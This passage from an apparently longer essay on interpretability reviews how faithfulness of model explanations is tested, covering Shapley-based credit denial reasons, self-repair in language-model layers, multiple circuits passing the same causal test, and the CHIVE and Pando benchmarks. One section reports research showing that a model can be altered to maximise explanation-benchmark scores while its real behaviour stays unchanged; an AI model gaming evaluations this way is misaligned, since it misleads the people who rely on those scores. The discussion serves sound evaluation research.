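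The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure first combines related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then chooses an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the profile's score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the letter. The procedure includes no explicit faithfulness score, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it ranks possible letters exactly as one such score would. That score is the correlation, across sets of factors, between the drop in the applicant's score when the set is replaced with reference values and the fraction of the letter's reasons that are in the set.

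They then ask which of its choices the setting justifies, including the reference profile. The letter explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so a comparison with someone who only just qualified makes sense. That comparison also shows the applicant what they lacked, while a comparison with an excellent borrower may list weaknesses that didn't affect the decision. The official interpretation includes a similar example, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. But it also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, so the rules don't require a reference who only just qualified.

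The other choice is how to credit factors that act together, and the setting doesn't determine the answer. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Shapley share | Drop in risk score if corrected alone |
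|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, even though correcting the use of credit alone would lower the risk score more than correcting either of those alone. If the credit-use entry in the applicant's file was wrong, the letter would give them no reason to check it.

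Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't solve the problem. Shanklin and colleagues consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to have any effect, just as deleting one suspicious word doesn't change the spam filter's score. The ranking also works poorly for the applicant in the table. It would put credit history and use of credit first, but correcting both lowers the risk score by only 4, because correcting one already removes the joint effect. Correcting missed payments and inquiries lowers it by 5.5, and correcting missed payments and use of credit lowers it by 7.

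The best pair of reasons therefore depends on whether the letter is meant to divide responsibility, identify the most useful single correction or suggest a set of changes. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, and they leave two of the three components, the assessment and the aggregation, for later work. Even so, a lender that followed their analysis of the case would have to justify using Shapley values by the purpose of the letter, not just by claiming that the values are faithful.

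### Building a method to win its own test

Once researchers have chosen a score, someone can build a method to maximise it. One score that Chan and colleagues studied is the correlation between the importance a method assigns to each word and the effect of removing that word. Single-word deletion defines a word's importance as that effect, so its correlation is perfect unless all the effects are equal.

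A method can also maximise more complicated scores. When Edin and colleagues search for the highest possible AOPC, they also find the order of removal that produces it. That order ranks the features, so the search is itself an attribution method, and if the search is exact, no other method can have a higher AOPC. Edin and colleagues mention the objection that such scores may measure how closely other methods resemble the score's own implicit method.

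Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that a developer can raise a score without improving the explanations. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) They greatly increased a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores while its predictions and explanations on ordinary test inputs stayed the same. Their strategy works because an extracted explanation and the text left after removing it tend to look different from each other and from ordinary inputs.

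For example, suppose a developer changes the toy spam filter so that an isolated fragment of a message always scores 6 and a message with a gap always scores 0. For an explanation that names only "prize", comprehensiveness was originally 0 and sufficiency was 2. After the change, removing the word lowers the score from 6 to 0, and keeping only the word leaves it at 6. Both metrics now have their best possible values, but the filter scores real messages as before because none of them is a fragment or has a gap.

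Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a set of scores meant to prevent a different trick, in which the choice of highlighted words reveals the answer. For example, an explanation could highlight the first word of every spam message and the last word of every non-spam message, whatever the words are. They found that a simple method that encodes the label this way could still inflate the EVAL-X scores arbitrarily.

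Defenders of influence tests can reply that optimising for a test is fair if the evaluator chose the claim to be tested beforehand. Suppose an engineer wants to know how much the spam score would fall if a spammer deleted any one word. Single-word deletion gives exactly the right answer, and it would be odd to reject the method because it was designed to do so. Its perfect test result is misleading only if someone presents it as evidence for another claim, such as that the method accounts for the whole spam score or will predict the effect of deleting two words.

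Many papers don't state such a claim. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. These percentages are approximate, since the team checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. They argue that no single test covers every aspect of faithfulness, and ask researchers to choose tests that match a stated objective and to make claims that an experiment could refute.

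Fixing the claim beforehand stops researchers from trying several scores and reporting the one that favours their method. It doesn't stop the manipulation that Hsia and colleagues describe, because the developer of the altered spam filter could have known the score from the start. To prevent this manipulation, the evaluator also has to specify that the claim concerns real messages and test it on realistic changes, such as replacing "prize" with another word that fits the sentence. The evaluator can announce this rule in advance and keep the test messages secret until the developer has submitted the filter and its explanations.

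## Is influence on the output enough for an explanation?

Even if an evaluator states the claim before testing it, replaces features without creating inputs unlike the model's training data, and measures every effect exactly, the evaluator may still not know how the model produced its output.

### Backups that hide an effect

The toy spam filter computes its score as s = 4·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3. Deleting "prize" or "winner" alone doesn't change the score, but deleting both lowers it from 6 to 2. Someone who measures the effect of deleting each word separately can therefore wrongly conclude that the filter ignores both, even if the measurements are exact.

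Language models have a more active kind of backup, in which later parts change what they do after a researcher removes an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how far that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers respond.

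For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that use its output. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 added more to the word's score (attention layers move information between tokens). Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer adds 10 points and later layers restore 7 when it is removed, an ablation test measures its influence as only 3.

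Compensation can even hide an effect completely. Suppose the output is x + f, where x is 5 and f comes from a later component. If f is 0 while x is present and becomes 5 when x is ablated, the output is always 5. If f always equals −x, the output is always 0. Ablating x changes the output in neither case, although x supplies the whole output in the first and contributes nothing to it in the second.

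McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for the output, the layer that produces it in the intact network or the layers that take over after the ablation. The answer depends on what one wants to know. An engineer who plans to remove the layer needs the total effect of 3, while someone who wants to know how the intact model reached its answer needs the direct effect of 10. An attribution of 10 would be correct for the second purpose but would do badly in an ordinary ablation test.

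Defenders of influence tests can reply that these cases call for better interventions. An evaluator can remove the layer while holding every later layer at its original value, to measure the direct effect, or remove several components together, as with the two words. Removing components together is difficult because there are so many combinations. The model has 32 attention layers and 32 layers of neurons, which make 2,016 pairs, 41,664 sets of three and about 18 billion billion sets in all. An SAE with 65,536 latents has more than 2 billion pairs.

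Researchers can sometimes find a backup by comparing each layer's contribution before and after a removal. McGrath and colleagues found that removing an attention layer left most later attention layers almost unchanged, so this comparison can reveal which one compensated. It would not work for the spam filter, because x2 is 1 whether or not "prize" is there. Researchers would have to remove both words to discover that x2 was a backup.

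Researchers can also choose a set of latents in advance and remove them all. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, on a task in which the prompt pairs trigger words with an answer and the model has to find the triggers among distracting words. They selected nine latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples. Removing all nine lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The set mattered, but the experiment doesn't show which of the nine the model needed. Testing every subset would take 511 ablations per prompt, which is feasible for nine latents but not for the 78 they selected for another task.

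### Several mechanisms that pass the same test

Testing every combination might still not reveal a single mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined a network so small that they could try every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can calculate XOR in several ways, including:

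- (x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)
- (x1 and not x2) or (x2 and not x1)

Both formulas give the right answer for all four inputs but use different intermediate results. To explain how the network computes XOR, a researcher has to find out which intermediate results it uses.

Méloux and colleagues first ran a replication test, in which they kept one part of the network, called a circuit, deleted the rest and checked the answers. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates that fitted the units' activations, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit.

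In their causal test, the researchers match each intermediate result of a formula to a group of units in the network. They then replace values in both the formula and the network with those from another input, and check that the outputs agree. For example, in the formula that uses "x1 and x2" as an intermediate result, the input (1, 0) makes that result 0 and the output 1. Replacing the result with its value on (1, 1), which is 1, changes the formula's output to 0. The network's output should also become 0 when the matching units receive their values from (1, 1).

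Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas and found 159 matches that passed this test perfectly, including some for each formula. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a spare unit, so the counts probably overstate the number of really different explanations. But the two formulas describe different algorithms, and the causal test did not distinguish them.

Many similar networks had the same problem. Fewer than 2% had exactly one such match, and the median number of matches rose from 8 in networks with two units per layer to 3,700 in those with five. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn up to four logic functions at once, which suggests that a large model with many tasks might have fewer alternative explanations, although nobody can list every circuit in such a model. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found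 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

One response is that a user doesn't need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts or controls the output. Méloux and colleagues treat this as reasonable, and it seems right for someone who will only make changes like those already tested. It is riskier for an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability by deleting the circuit behind it, since another circuit might do the same job. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

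### A correct effect with the wrong label

Researchers can know exactly which unit changes the output and still be wrong about what it represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. It chooses the masculine "el", and researchers find a neuron that determines this choice. In the training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor.

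In sentences like these, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is inferring gender from a profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it represents "male", the model is only expressing the gender it was given in other sentences, and the neuron's role in choosing "el" is not evidence of bias. More ablations on the same kind of sentence won't show which label is right, because both predict the same effect. The researchers need to check whether the neuron activates on sentences that separate the two, such as one about a female doctor and one about a male teacher.

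### Effects that change with the prompt

A label can also be too narrow because a latent can have different effects on the output in different prompts. Ablation always subtracts the latent's direction from the activations, but the later layers' response also depends on the rest of the prompt.

Hoang and colleagues measured this variation in Gemma-2-2B, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 latents each. They removed a latent in up to 64 prompts where it was active and recorded the change in the score of every token in the vocabulary. To isolate the latent, they compared two SAE reconstructions of the activations, one with it and one without it. They then compared the directions of the changes, ignoring their sizes. One of their measures is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts:

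C = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ vᵢ·vₖ, for i ≠ k,

where n is the number of prompts and vᵢ is the change in prompt i, scaled to length 1. Suppose removing a latent lowers only the score for "apple" in two prompts and only the score for "car" in a third. The two "apple" changes have a similarity of 1 and the other two pairs have 0, so C is ⅓. A value near 1 would mean that the latent affects the same tokens in nearly the same proportions everywhere.

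They studied latents linked to copying words, following rules and translating. They also studied latents that an automated search had selected because they changed which country the model gives for a city. The table adds up the results for the three SAEs, leaving out city latents with fewer than eight usable prompts. A latent selected for more than one task is counted once for each.

| Pattern of effects | Copying, rule and translation tasks | Cities and countries |
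|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 | 25 |
| A few shared dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Opposite directions or separate groups | 0 | 26 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 74 | 2,589 |
| No category fitted | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Very few latents had one consistent direction of effect, even for facts about cities. The factual latents had more structure, with about 19% varying along only a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of the others. More than half of the latents in both groups fitted no category, so the study doesn't establish what most of the effects look like. It also covers only one layer of one small model.

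Some of the variation comes from describing effects as changes to particular tokens. A latent that helps copy a word should affect "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, yet it could have a consistent effect on the score of whichever word the model ought to copy. The results are therefore a good reason not to expect a fixed steering direction to work in every prompt, but they don't show that a latent has no consistent role. Someone who labels the latent has to say whether it promotes a particular word or helps with an operation such as copying.

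### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many disputes in interpretability arise because researchers make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which separates questions about associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case (counterfactuals). They illustrate the ladder with a model's refusals of harmful requests.

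| Evidence | What it supports | What needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in a layer predict refusal | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer computes the refusal |
| Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | This change affects refusal in the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| A particular change makes the model refuse one jailbreak | The change would have caused a refusal on that prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

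On this view, an SAE label that predicts when a latent activates is evidence of an association. Ablating a circuit gives evidence about an intervention, but only for the kind of ablation and the prompts used. Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The remaining explanations include both formulas for the XOR network, and both "doctor" and "male" for the translation neuron.

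Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about specified changes to activations. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Claims that use human concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", are harder to test. The researcher has to know which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm, and can't learn that from rerunning the model alone.

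Their standard accepts evidence other than influence. An association is enough for detecting harmful requests if it holds on new data. Claiming that a feature causes refusal requires an intervention, and naming the feature also requires evidence that the name is accurate.

### Do CHIVE and Pando support the case for influence?

If causal claims need causal evidence, tools that estimate influence should help someone predict the effects of changes better than tools that read activations. Two benchmarks from 2026 fit this. In CHIVE, where agents predicted the effects of prompt edits, tools that read activations did not help. In Pando, where agents predicted decisions based on planted rules, gradient-based attribution gave a modest gain. Zhong and colleagues found a larger gain when agents had fewer examples. With three example decisions instead of ten, the agent using relevance patching outperformed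 the agent without tools by about 10 percentage points when the models' own explanations were missing or misleading.

An agent in either benchmark has to work out which parts of the input affect the output. A gradient estimates that effect, which an activation alone doesn't show. When Zhong and colleagues used each tool's scores to separate the fields in the planted rule from the others, both gradient methods had an AUROC above 0.79, while SAE scores were at about 0.50, or chance.

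But circuit tracing and the SAE latents ranked by gradient also use attribution to estimate influence, and neither brought a reliable gain in Pando. The successful methods scored each named field directly, so an agent could use the scores without interpreting a latent's label. Part of their advantage may therefore come from how they presented the information.

The two benchmarks also tested mostly different tools. Only SAEs appeared in both, and they brought no reliable gain in either. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients on CHIVE, and Zhong and colleagues did not test activation oracles or natural-language autoencoders on Pando. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack the necessary causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

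The tasks differed in ways that could matter as much as the tools. Pando's rules were random, so an agent could not use general knowledge to work out whether a car's colour or its price mattered. In CHIVE, an agent could often guess the cause of a behaviour by reading the conversation, so any tool had less to add. Pando's models were also small and fine-tuned on a narrow task, while CHIVE used models with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters and studied behaviour that nobody had planted in them.

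Gradients would also be harder to use on CHIVE. In Pando, the quantity of interest is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". CHIVE found, for example, that a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. No single token score captures that behaviour, so a researcher would first have to turn it into a number. The edits in CHIVE also replace or remove whole phrases, and a gradient can be badly wrong about the effect of changes that large.

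A fairer comparison would run both gradients and activation-reading tools on the Pando models and the CHIVE claims. Critics could object that gradients, like the steering and patching that CHIVE excluded, have an unfair advantage because they estimate the effect of changing the activations. If gradients helped on both benchmarks and activation-reading tools helped on neither, the case for influence would be much stronger. If gradients failed on CHIVE, their gain on Pando might be limited to simple planted rules with clearly labelled fields.
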